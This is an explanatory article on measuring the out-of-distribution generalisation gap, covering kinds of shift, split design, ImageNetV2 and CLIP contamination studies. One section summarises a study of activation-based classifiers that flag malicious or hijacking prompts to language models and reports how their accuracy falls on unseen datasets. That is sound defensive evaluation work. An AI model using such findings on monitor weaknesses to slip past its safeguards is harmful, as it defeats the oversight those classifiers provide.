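# Measuring the out-of-distribution generalisation gap and using it to set priorities

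## What the gap is and what it is used for

The out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation gap is the difference between a machine-learning model's score on data like its training data and its score on data that differ from the training data in some stated way. Developers usually test a model on examples set aside from the same collection as the training examples. That score is a good forecast of the model's performance as long as later data are of the same sort, but often they are not. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gives the example of a recommender system trained on users in the United States and then used in other countries. Similarly, a program that finds tumours in microscope images may be trained on slides from three hospitals and then used at another.

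Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured the gap for the hospital case in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for studying such changes. Their tumour classifier scored 93.2% on tissue from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% on tissue from a new hospital.

### Distributions, expected loss and the gap

A distribution P describes how often each possible case occurs. For a classifier, a case is a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct label. In the tumour data, which *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes, x is a 96-by-96-pixel patch of a scanned slide of lymph-node tissue, and y records whether pathologists marked tumour anywhere in the central 32 by 32 pixels. Two hospitals that stain their slides differently have different distributions even if their patients are alike.

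The model is a function f that assigns a predicted label to each input. A loss function ℓ puts a number on the difference between the prediction and the correct label; the simplest one counts 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The model's expected loss, or risk, is the average of that number over the whole distribution. In much the same notation as Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, it is

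$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\ell(f(x), y)\,]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, accuracy is simply 1 minus this quantity.

Nobody has every case in P, so developers estimate the expected loss from a held-out test set, a sample of labelled cases not used in training. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the usual routine, in which developers fit the model's parameters on one part of the data, monitor training on a validation set, and use the test set only at the end. They warn that teams reuse the same data over many development cycles, which leaks information from the test set into training and makes the reported performance less accurate.

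Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. Arjovsky gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents, for which new UN documents are an ID test and requests from ordinary users are an OOD test. Arjovsky counts any statistical difference as OOD, including longer sentences or a change in how often certain words occur. Almost every real use is OOD to some degree by this definition, so the label means little without a description of what has changed.

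The gap itself is a subtraction:

$$\text{OOD gap} = S_{\text{ID}} - S_{\text{OOD}}$$

Here S is any score for which higher is better, so a positive gap is a drop in performance. For a loss, where lower is better, the subtraction has to be reversed to keep the sign. The ID score is the reference score, and there are several ways to obtain one.

The tumour classifier's training set held 302,436 patches from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. The ID test used 33,560 other patches from the same 30 slides, and the OOD test used 85,054 patches from ten slides at a different hospital. Accuracy was 93.2% on the ID test and 70.3% on the OOD test, a gap of 22.9 percentage points. Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so random guessing would score 50%, and the classifier lost more than half of its advantage over chance at the new hospital. Its error rate more than quadrupled, from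 6.8% to 29.7%. These results are for image networks from 2020, averaged over training runs that varied by several points, and they do not show how a current model would do on the same slides.

### The classical generalisation gap and OOD detection

Statistical learning theory has an older "generalisation gap": the score on the training examples minus the score on fresh examples from the same distribution. It measures overfitting, the extent to which a model has fitted the accidents of its training sample. The two gaps add up:

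$$S_{\text{train}} - S_{\text{OOD}} = (S_{\text{train}} - S_{\text{ID}}) + (S_{\text{ID}} - S_{\text{OOD}})$$

Suppose a tumour classifier correctly labels 99% of its training patches, 93% of fresh patches from the same hospitals and 70% of patches from a new hospital. The classical gap is 99 − 93 = 6 points, and the OOD gap is 93 − 70 = 23 points. More slides from the original hospitals should shrink the classical gap, but there is no general reason to expect them to shrink the OOD gap much.

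Authors do not use the two names consistently. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of how language models learn deductive reasoning, defines "generalization gap" as ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, where the OOD problems are harder than those in training. This is the OOD gap under the classical name, so readers have to check the formula to know which gap the phrase refers to.

OOD detection is a different task from measuring the OOD gap. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of detection research, defines the field's aim as identifying test samples that come from a distribution other than the training distribution. A detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold, whether or not the model's answer is right. The OOD gap concerns inputs for which a right answer is available to the model. Most detection research instead deals with semantic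 shift, where the new inputs belong to classes the model has never seen. A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" has no correct answer for a photograph of an aeroplane, so its accuracy on aeroplanes is zero by construction and reporting a gap would be pointless.

Detectors are also a poor substitute for measuring the gap. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common methods detect whether the model is uncertain or whether its internal features look atypical, and that neither means the input comes from another distribution. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A standard feature-based detector separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the network had learned nothing that distinguishes dogs from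 cats. Conversely, a detector at the new hospital might flag every slide for its unusual colour even though the tumour classifier still gets them right.

### Kinds of shift

It helps to split the distribution into factors, which one can do in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, while P(y | x), the relation between input and label, stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as its usual causes in medicine. Several of these often change together. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on high-resolution 3-tesla brain scans of mostly older patients and then applied to ordinary 1.5-tesla scans of a population with a different spread of ages. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work pointing to staining as the main difference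 between hospitals in the tumour data. A model can fail under covariate shift even though the correct rule has not changed, because training fits the rule only where there were training examples, and the new hospital's slides may lie where there were few or none.

Label shift, which medical authors call prevalence shift, is a change in P(y), the frequency of each label, while each class looks the same as before. A classifier that recognises 95% of tumour patches and 85% of normal ones scores 90% on a balanced test set. At a hospital where only one patch in ten contains tumour, it scores 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 85 = 86%, a gap of 4 points, although its accuracy on each class is unchanged. If the two rates were swapped, it would score 94% at the new hospital and the gap would be negative. Label shift accounts for none of the 22.9 points in the WILDS result, because Koh and colleagues balanced the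 classes in every set. A hospital that ran the same classifier on its natural mix of tissue would get a different figure.

Conditional shift is a change in the relation between input and label. Pathologists at the new hospital might draw tumour borders more generously, so the same patch gets a different label. Castro and colleagues note that a model trained on hand-drawn outlines learns one team's way of drawing them. Such a model will be marked wrong wherever the convention differs. Koh and colleagues found a biological case in data on how proteins bind to DNA, where the same DNA sequence can carry different labels in different cell types. More inputs with the old labels cannot help in these cases.

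These kinds of shift overlap. By Bayes' rule, a change in prevalence also changes P(y | x), because an ambiguous patch is less likely to be tumour where tumours are rare. Distinguishing them is still useful because their remedies differ. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a light recalibration of the model's outputs can often correct for prevalence shift, but only if nothing else has changed, while methods that work against a change of scanner fail against a change in prevalence. Working out how much each kind of shift contributes to a measured gap is a separate task.

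Shifts can also be classified by whether the test domains appear in training. Koh and colleagues treat the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions, each with its own distribution and weight. When the test domains are absent from training, as with the new hospital, they call the problem domain generalisation. When the test domains all appear in training and only their weights change, they call it subpopulation shift, and the usual concern is the domain where the model does worst. One of their satellite-image models classified land use correctly in 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa, so its average accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of images from each region.

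A distribution shift does not always produce a gap. Koh and colleagues also tested a set of driving images that varied in location, weather and time of day, and found no substantial drop in performance at naming the objects in each image. They left such datasets out of WILDS, so its gaps are large by selection.

### Three readers of one figure

An evaluator wants to know whether a published score will hold in a new setting. The tumour classifier's 93.2% was 23 points too high for the new hospital, but that gap applies only to that hospital. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested language models from two families, OLMo2 and OPT, on several OOD test sets during fine-tuning. After removing the part of each score that ID performance accounted for, they checked whether performance on one OOD set correlated with performance on another. They found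 no general pattern. For a given pair of test sets, the correlation could be positive or negative depending on the model.

The gap of 22.9 does little to help a data team decide what to collect next, because it could come from stain, scanner, patients or labelling habits, and each would require different data. The suspicion that stain is the cause comes from separate studies of similar slides. Yu and colleagues therefore want evaluation to include the reasons for a model's performance, so that a team can collect data for particular groups or attributes.

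Developers and buyers choose between models and decide whether any of them is ready. Sometimes they can't do more than that, as with rare diseases, which Yu and colleagues mention, where there may be too little data to train a better model. The OOD score itself matters most to a buyer, who needs to compare it with the level the job requires. If the new hospital needs 90% accuracy, a model that scores 80% in distribution and 78% at that hospital is unfit despite its gap of 2 points, though it is still a better choice than the one that scores 70.3%.

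In *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities*, Niv and Rabin (2025) report the gap beside OOD accuracy. They argue that OOD accuracy alone does not show how far a model has fallen from its ID level, and they use the gap to measure this sensitivity to the shift. They compared three neural network designs for graphs, which are data in the form of points joined by links: vGIN passes messages between neighbouring points, MHA uses attention across the whole graph, and GPS combines the two. They trained each design with seven methods and tested it under four shifts. Some of their results follow, in per cent and percentage points.

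| Task and shift | Model and training method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, new colour | MHA, GroupDRO | 48.3 | 37.1 | 11.2 |
| Handwritten digits, new colour | GPS, Mixup | 92.8 | 56.4 | 36.4 |
| Handwritten digits, new colour | GPS, ordinary training | 89.3 | 87.0 | 2.3 |
| Sentence sentiment, new length | vGIN, DANN | 89.9 | 77.6 | 12.3 |
| Sentence sentiment, new length | MHA, IRM | 86.5 | 77.9 | 8.6 |

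A buyer who chose between the top two rows by the smaller gap would get the model that misreads nearly two digits in three. Its gap is small because its ID accuracy was already low, and a model that guessed at random would have no gap. The two sentiment models are almost equally accurate under the shift, so the choice between them hardly matters to a buyer, but it matters to an evaluator because the ID test alone would have put vGIN more than 3 points ahead. Niv and Rabin found that models with high OOD accuracy usually have a small gap too, as in the third row, but the exceptions make both columns necessary. Koh and colleagues likewise encourage developers to publish the ID and OOD scores together, so that others can see whether an improvement comes from a better model overall or from one that the shift affects less.

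Two models can have similar OOD accuracies and gaps but still differ internally. On another of the graph tasks, two versions of MHA had OOD accuracies of 92.5% and 92.6% and gaps of about 1 point, yet one separated the classes much less cleanly in its internal features. Niv and Rabin take this as a reason to look beyond accuracy, though the result doesn't establish whether that model would do worse under some further shift.

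All of these readers depend on labelled cases from the new setting. Castro and colleagues point out that real-world data after deployment come without correct labels, which makes performance hard or impossible to assess. Where only unlabelled data exist, researchers try to predict the OOD score from signs such as the model's confidence, but measuring it requires collecting and labelling the shifted cases.

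## Building the shifted test set

Before collecting shifted cases, an evaluator should write down the claim about use that the test has to support. "The classifier is robust" is too vague, because no particular set of cases could refute it. "A tumour classifier trained on slides from three hospitals will work at hospitals that supplied no training slides" determines most of the design. The test slides have to come from another hospital, and they may differ from the training slides in stain, scanner and patients at once, since a new hospital brings all these changes. A claim that the classifier tolerates a change of scanner needs a different set, in which the same slides go through two scanners.

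Koh and colleagues chose the splits and scores in WILDS with specialists in each field. An ecologist, for example, may train an animal-recognition model on photographs from one set of automatic cameras and use it on photographs from new cameras. The wildlife dataset in WILDS therefore uses different cameras for training and testing. It contains 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras.

### The order of work

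The claim being tested determines what kind of shift the evaluator must find in existing data or create. Not every shift makes a useful test. Koh and colleagues wanted shifts that a model could in principle learn to handle, so they supplied training data from several domains and marked each case with its domain. For example, if all the training slides came from one scanner, nothing in them would show that scanners vary, and it would be hard to blame the training method for a failure on slides from another.

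The next step is to set aside whole domains instead of a share of the cases from each. For example, photographs from one wildlife camera have the same background and tend to show the same few species. If that camera's photographs are in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by associating the background with the animals. The unit to hold out is whatever will be new when the model is used, such as a camera, hospital, patient or customer.

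Even then, records in different domains can be linked. A patient may have had scans at two hospitals, or two websites may carry the same article. The evaluator has to search for shared identifiers, exact copies and near copies, and put all linked records on the same side of the split. Deleting copies from the training data is better than deleting them from the test set, because it keeps the test set's mix of cases intact. If the model has already been trained, the evaluator can only delete from the test set, which tends to remove the most common and formulaic cases. If the model was trained on much of the web, the evaluator may not be able to search for linked records at all.

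ID test examples can also be linked to training examples. In the tumour data, the ID test patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so the score of 93.2% is for new patches from known slides. The score might be lower on new slides from the same hospitals, in which case part of the 22.9-point gap would come from testing on new slides rather than on a new hospital.

Finally, the developer must not use the test domain to make any choice about the model, including the training method, when to stop training and the threshold for calling a patch a tumour. The tumour data cover five hospitals, so a developer could train on three, use the fourth to choose between models and test once on the fifth. With fewer domains, the developer can hold out each training domain in turn to make these choices. Choosing the version that does best on the test domain makes that domain part of development.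 Yu and colleagues list this leak among the problems of published OOD benchmarks.

### What each kind of split can support

| Split | Test cases | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random share of all cases | The model works on new cases from the sources it was trained on |
| Leave-one-domain-out | All cases from one source, with each source taking a turn | The training method yields a model that works on a new source of a similar sort |
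| Time | All cases after a cut-off date | A model trained on data up to that date works in the period that follows |
| Cluster or scaffold | Whole groups of similar cases | The model works on cases that differ from the training cases in the property used for grouping |
| Synthetic corruption | Altered copies of ID cases | The model tolerates that alteration at that strength |

A random split measures ID performance, so it can supply the reference score but not the OOD score. Leave-one-domain-out evaluation trains a separate model for each held-out domain. The released model has usually been trained on all the domains, so none of these scores measures its performance. The scores are evidence about the training method, and their spread shows how much the result depends on which domain is held out.

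Time splits suit models that will stay in use for months or years. A random split would let the model train on cases that came after the test cases, which is impossible in use. But a time split covers only the changes that occurred in one period, such as the year after the training data, and little may have changed in that time.

Chemists use scaffold splits, which group molecules by their core structure, or scaffold. WILDS includes 437,929 molecules with 120,084 different scaffolds. Koh and colleagues keep the training and test scaffolds separate, so a model can't succeed by recognising close relatives of molecules it has already seen. A cluster split applies the same idea to data without such a natural grouping, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as similar. Broader clusters put the test cases further from the training cases and tend to produce a larger gap, so readers need to know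 how the clusters were formed to interpret the result.

When a test set is made by adding corruptions such as noise or blur, each altered image can be compared with its original. The objects and the label stay the same, so any difference in score comes from the corruption. This is good evidence about the corruption itself, but weak evidence about real changes such as a move to a new hospital. Koh and colleagues cite work in which models withstood image corruptions but not shifts between datasets, and a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently harmed it on real satellite images. They also cite a case in which training with artificial blur helped on real blurry photographs.

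An evaluator can also make up the data entirely. Yu and colleagues give an example from earlier work on learning rules that hold across domains:

$$X_{\text{inv}} \sim N(0, E^2), \qquad Y = X_{\text{inv}} + N(0, E^2), \qquad X_{\text{sp}} = Y + N(0, 1)$$

Here N(0, E²) is random noise with variance E², and E differs between domains. The feature X_inv is a cause of the target Y, and X_sp is an effect of Y. The best linear prediction of Y from both features gives X_sp a weight of E²/(1 + E²), which is 0.5 in a domain with E = 1 and 0.9 in one with E = 3. Weights learned in one domain are therefore wrong in the other, but if a model uses only X_inv, the best weight is 1 in both. Evaluators know which feature is unstable in such data, so they can test whether a training method relies on it, but they can't learn from this test how often real data have the same structure.

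### Malicious-prompt classifiers on unseen datasets

Splitting the same data differently can change how well a model appears to perform. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested classifiers that decide whether a prompt to a language model is benign or malicious, meaning an attempt to misuse or hijack the model. Their input is the language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. The benchmark holds about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets use the same system prompt and contain the same kind of attack, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 domains.

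The metric is ROC AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. A simple linear classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from six of the datasets that also supplied training data. Five-fold cross-validation, in which each random fifth of the prompts serves once as the test set, gave 0.996. Fomin then trained on 16 datasets at a time and tested on the remaining one. The AUC over all these held-out predictions was 0.912, which is 8.4 points below cross-validation. The classifier ranked about one malicious–benign pair in 250 in the wrong order under cross-validation, and about one in 11 when whole datasets were left out.

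Random splits inflated accuracy partly because of how the benchmark was assembled. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a classifier can label these prompts correctly just by recognising their source. A separate classifier using the same activations identified the source dataset for 89.1% of prompts, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18. Source recognition can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears in datasets that mix the two classes, such as Jayavibhav and Qualifire in the table below (accuracy in per cent).

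| Dataset | Dataset's own test split | Whole dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different prompts. For Mosscap, the first covers 27,728 prompts and the second a sample of 10,114. Deepset's own test split has only 116 prompts. This matters little for the large gaps, but the gaps for the last two datasets are hardly distinguishable.

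Fomin argues that the average gap of 8.4 points understates the problem, because benign datasets on which the classifier makes almost no errors pull the average down. Even when it had never seen the dataset, the classifier was right on 99.6% of prompts from Dolly and 98.0% from OpenOrca, two collections of ordinary instructions, so the accuracy gaps on them can't exceed 0.4 and 2.0 points. Together they make up 19% of the benchmark, and without them average accuracy on held-out datasets would fall from 81.8% to about 78%. On five of the datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts, the average gap was 12.5 points. Including a sixth mixed dataset, BIPIA, in which 95.3% of prompts are malicious, more than triples the gap, to 41.1 points.

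The figure of 8.4 points could also be too large, because the AUC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best threshold for calling a prompt malicious ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Some of the wrongly ordered pairs may come from these differences in scale, which wouldn't affect a single classifier in use. The accuracies for separate datasets don't have this problem, but they depend on the threshold, which Fomin set at 0.5 throughout.

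The design still allows two kinds of leakage. The first comes from duplicates. Fomin put exact duplicates across datasets at 10.5%, all of them benign prompts that appear in more than one benign dataset. Leaving out a whole dataset doesn't fix this, although the paper says it does, because the copies in other datasets stay in the training data. Those copies make the held-out benign prompts easier, so removing them would probably widen the gap, as Fomin also expects. The second leak is in model selection. Fomin repeated the comparison on three more language models and chose which layer's activations to use based on accuracy on the held-out datasets. The gaps were 8.0, 15.4 and 16.5 points, and this selection should also make them look smaller than they are.

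Fomin also held out whole categories of prompts, such as all datasets of plainly harmful requests, which lowered the AUC by a further 2.8 points. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two datasets in that category resemble each other, so with only one held out, the classifier could still train on the other. Leaving out one dataset therefore tests whether a classifier can handle a new collection of familiar attacks, but testing it on new kinds of attack requires leaving out a whole category. Neither method tests it against attackers who adapt their prompts to the classifier.

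### The ImageNetV2 case

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, was the standard test for image classifiers in the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) suspected that years of tuning against the same test images had inflated the published scores. To find out, they built a second test set that was meant to have no shift from the original.

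Recht and colleagues collected new photographs from Flickr, which ImageNet had also used, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. As in the original project, they showed paid online workers grids of 48 images and asked them to pick those that contained a given object. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who picked it is the image's selection frequency. The grids also included original ImageNet images, which gave the team selection frequencies for both sets. They then sampled ten new images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the originals. The resulting set of 10,000 images is now known as ImageNetV2.

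Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, with the best model falling from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error could explain about one point of the drop. Overfitting to the old test images was also an unlikely cause. The two scores followed a close linear trend, and newer models, which had had more chance to overfit, lost no more accuracy than older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images must be slightly harder, despite the effort to match them to the old ones.

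They found that the scores were sensitive to the choice of images. They built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, with stricter rules about selection frequency. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 3.2 points lower on images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 and 2.1 points higher on the ten most often selected images in each class. On the matched set, it was 11.8 points lower. The labels in all three sets appeared correct on manual review, so the selection rule alone changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

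Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching procedure. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would pick it, but ten workers give only a rough estimate. For any one image, the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but using these estimates to pick images from two pools that differ in quality introduces bias. ImageNet's images had already passed a filter in the original project, while the Flickr candidates included many poor examples.

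Suppose, with made-up numbers, that every image is either clear, with a true selection frequency of 0.9, or doubtful, with one of 0.5, and that 80% of ImageNet images are clear but only 30% of Flickr images are. Take one image from each pool that seven of ten workers selected. A doubtful image gets exactly seven votes about twice as often as a clear one does. The ImageNet image is still probably clear, because most images in its pool are, and its expected true frequency is 0.76. The Flickr image is probably a doubtful one that got more votes than expected, and its expected true frequency is 0.57. The evaluator has matched the two images at 0.7, but the one in the new set is harder on average. Because classifiers do worse on images with a low selection frequency, matching 10,000 images this way makes the whole new set harder.

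A simple model in the paper shows how the bias depends on the number of workers, n. If the true frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β, and those in ImageNet follow one with α + 1 and β, then the frequencies in the matched set follow

$$p_{\text{V2}} = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

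With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the matched set behaves like a mixture of 71% ImageNet-like images and 29% unfiltered Flickr images. With 40 workers, the unfiltered share falls to 9%, but it never reaches zero however many workers are added.

Detecting the bias requires new votes, because the original ones were used to do the matching. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to picking out fair coins that happened to land heads ten times in a row, which look two-headed until someone flips them again. They collected new votes from 40 workers per image. Recht and colleagues had measured average frequencies of 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNetV2. The new votes gave 85.2% and 80.7%, so ImageNetV2 went from 2 points above ImageNet to 4.5 points below it. Both frequencies probably rose because the workers were better paid and screened, but this should not have favoured either set, since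 the workers could not tell which one an image came from. The original votes also suggest a bias. When Engstrom and colleagues redid the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

They then estimated what accuracy on ImageNetV2 would be if its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. Reweighting the images by the new votes cut the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes still give a noisy estimate of an image's selection frequency. A standard statistical correction for that noise reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and modelling the noise explicitly reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore came from the selection of images, though the exact split depends on the statistical model.

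Many photographs in both sets show several objects, but the test accepts only one answer. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) allowed 315 models as many guesses per image as the image has valid labels, and report that the gap between the two sets shrank substantially. They attribute much of the original drop to a higher share of multi-label images in ImageNetV2. An earlier estimate that they cite, based on 1,000 images from each set, is 30.0% for ImageNet and 34.4% for ImageNetV2. A 4.4-point difference in share can't account for more than 4.4 points of accuracy, so on those figures the explanation would also need the multi-label images in ImageNetV2 to be harder than those in ImageNet. The effect of multi-label images may also overlap with the selection bias, so the two can't simply be added.

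Some labels in ImageNetV2 are wrong, and it is hard to agree on which. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), two judges re-examined a sample of the images, many of them selected because classifiers get them wrong. Both judges reached a decision on 721 images that a previous relabelling had marked as mislabelled, and they flagged 414 of those. It is still unsettled how much of the remaining 3.6 points is a real loss of ability.

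### Signs of a badly built set

Leakage is the most likely fault when the OOD score is surprisingly close to the ID score. The evaluator can compare accuracy on test cases with and without a near copy in the training data, then recompute the gap without the copies. It also helps to train a classifier to predict each case's domain, as Fomin did. If the classifier does this easily and some domains contain only one label, random splits of those data will make the reference score too high.

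A change in labelling rules can produce a gap with no change in the model's ability. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the original ImageNet images had to satisfy two groups of workers, years apart, while the new ones had to satisfy only the later group. The best protection is to have the same people label old and new cases in one session without knowing which is which. If they disagree with the old labels on 5% of the ID cases, rescoring the model with the new labels could move the reference score by up to 5 points, so the evaluator should report the gap under both sets of labels.

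A claim may require a test set that varies several things at once, as with the new hospital, but then an evaluator can't tell whether the gap comes from the stain or the scanner. Yu and colleagues note that most visual OOD datasets cover only one kind of shift, and they encourage builders to include several relevant attributes in one dataset. An evaluator can then form a test set for each combination. Suppose a satellite-image model scores 60% on known regions in the training years, 55% on known regions in later years, 45% on new regions in the training years and 35% on new regions in later years. The score falls by 5 points when only the years change, 15 when only the regions change and 25 when both change, which is 5 points more than the two separate drops combined. A test set containing only new regions in later years would have shown just the 25-point gap.

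## Measuring the gap when the training data are vast or undisclosed

The tumour classifier learned from 30 known slides, so an evaluator can confirm that a new hospital supplied none of them. An evaluator can't do this for a model trained on much of the web, and it is less clear what "out-of-distribution" means for such a model. A test set is OOD only relative to a particular model's training data. For example, ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of the objects in ImageNet, is OOD for a classifier trained on ImageNet, where only about 1% of the images are drawings or other renditions. The same test may be ID for a model trained on web images, because the web contains many drawings.

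Training data are contaminated when they contain test items or close copies of them. Contamination of the OOD test raises the OOD score and hides part of the gap, while contamination of the ID test raises the reference score and exaggerates the gap. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "domain contamination" for a second kind of overlap, where the training data contain other material from the test's domain, such as different drawings in the same style. Domain contamination removes the shift that the test was supposed to contain.

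Many developers also keep their training data secret. If evaluators have the data, they can search it for overlap with the test questions or retrain the model without part of it. Otherwise, they need questions that are newly written, date from after training, or are kept private by their owner, so that the model can't have seen them.

### Searching the corpus

Much of the evidence on images concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learns to match images with captions and classifies an image by choosing the class whose caption fits best. Researchers can train their own versions on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. One such version scored 49.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, far more than expected of classifiers trained on ImageNet alone.

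Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M for near duplicates of the test images by comparing the features that a CLIP model computes for each image. LAION contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's own training set. If a duplicate helps only with the image it copies, duplicates account for at most 3.1 of CLIP's 49.4 points. The reference score had a similar problem, since ImageNet's training set contained near duplicates of 2.67% of the standard ImageNet test images.

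CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that loosely resembled images in LAION. It recognised 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart there and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. That difference can't all be attributed to the similar images, because a sketch with many lookalikes on the web probably shows a common object in a common pose, which is easier to recognise anyway.

Text searches are harder to interpret. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes two common filters. One removes training text that shares too many word sequences with the test, and the other removes text whose numerical representation is too close to a test item's. A reworded or translated question can get past the first filter, and what the second removes depends on the developer's threshold. A match shows that the model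 could have learned the item, though this may not have affected its score. If a search finds no matches, the training data may still contain copies that the search could not detect.

### Retraining without part of the corpus

To find out how much the similar images contributed, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed them and trained CLIP again. They first deleted redundant images from LAION and added ImageNet's training set, which left 201 million images. With s as the similarity between two images, they then removed a LAION image x if, for any test image t,

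$$s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

For each test sketch, they removed every image that was closer to it than the closest ImageNet image was. The remaining collection was still vast.

The rule removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell only from 68.7% to 68.3%. An ImageNet-trained classifier with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14% on the sketches, judging by the trend among such classifiers. The highly similar images therefore accounted for about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. The team attributed most of the rest to the scale and diversity of the training data.

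But the rule left many other sketches in the data. It would remove a sketch of a dog that closely resembled a test image but keep sketches of other animals. The team acknowledged this and did not claim to have measured true OOD performance, which would have required a way to label every training image by domain.

In the 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, as photographs do, while renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art have flat or simplified texture. The team used these labels to train classifiers, then sorted the whole collection with a high confidence threshold for accepting an image. They obtained 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets, then trained CLIP from scratch on several collections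 of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests, in per cent.

| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The model trained only on natural images did best on the natural-image tests, so the loss wasn't due to a generally weaker model. Swapping 13 million renditions back into the training set restored the accuracy. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

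The two studies seem to disagree because they removed different things. The earlier team removed close matches to six test sets from the training data in its 2023 study. When the later team ran its classifiers on that pruned data, at least 6.4% of the images were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% in LAION before pruning, so most of the renditions remained. CLIP can therefore do well on a sketch without having seen a close match, provided it has seen many other sketches. The 2024 result contradicts the earlier team's explanation, which credited scale and diversity in general, but it doesn't contradict their measurement. The absolute scores aren't comparable, because the earlier models had over three times as much training data and the later figures average several tests.

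For a buyer who wants a model that recognises sketches, CLIP's high score is real, and it hardly matters how CLIP achieved it. But the score is weak evidence that CLIP can handle styles it has never seen, and even the 17.8% may be slightly too high. In a hand-labelled check, about 5% of the images that the classifier accepted as natural were not natural, which would mean nearly 3 million such images in the training set.

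Retraining gives the most direct evidence of what a given part of a corpus contributes, but it requires the corpus and enough computing power to train a model more than once. Each of these small CLIP models took days to train on a machine with four or eight processors. The evidence is also about the retrained model, so applying it to a much larger one is an extrapolation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold at larger scales because the relative loss was so stable, but they had too few images to test this.

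### Arguing from overlap rates

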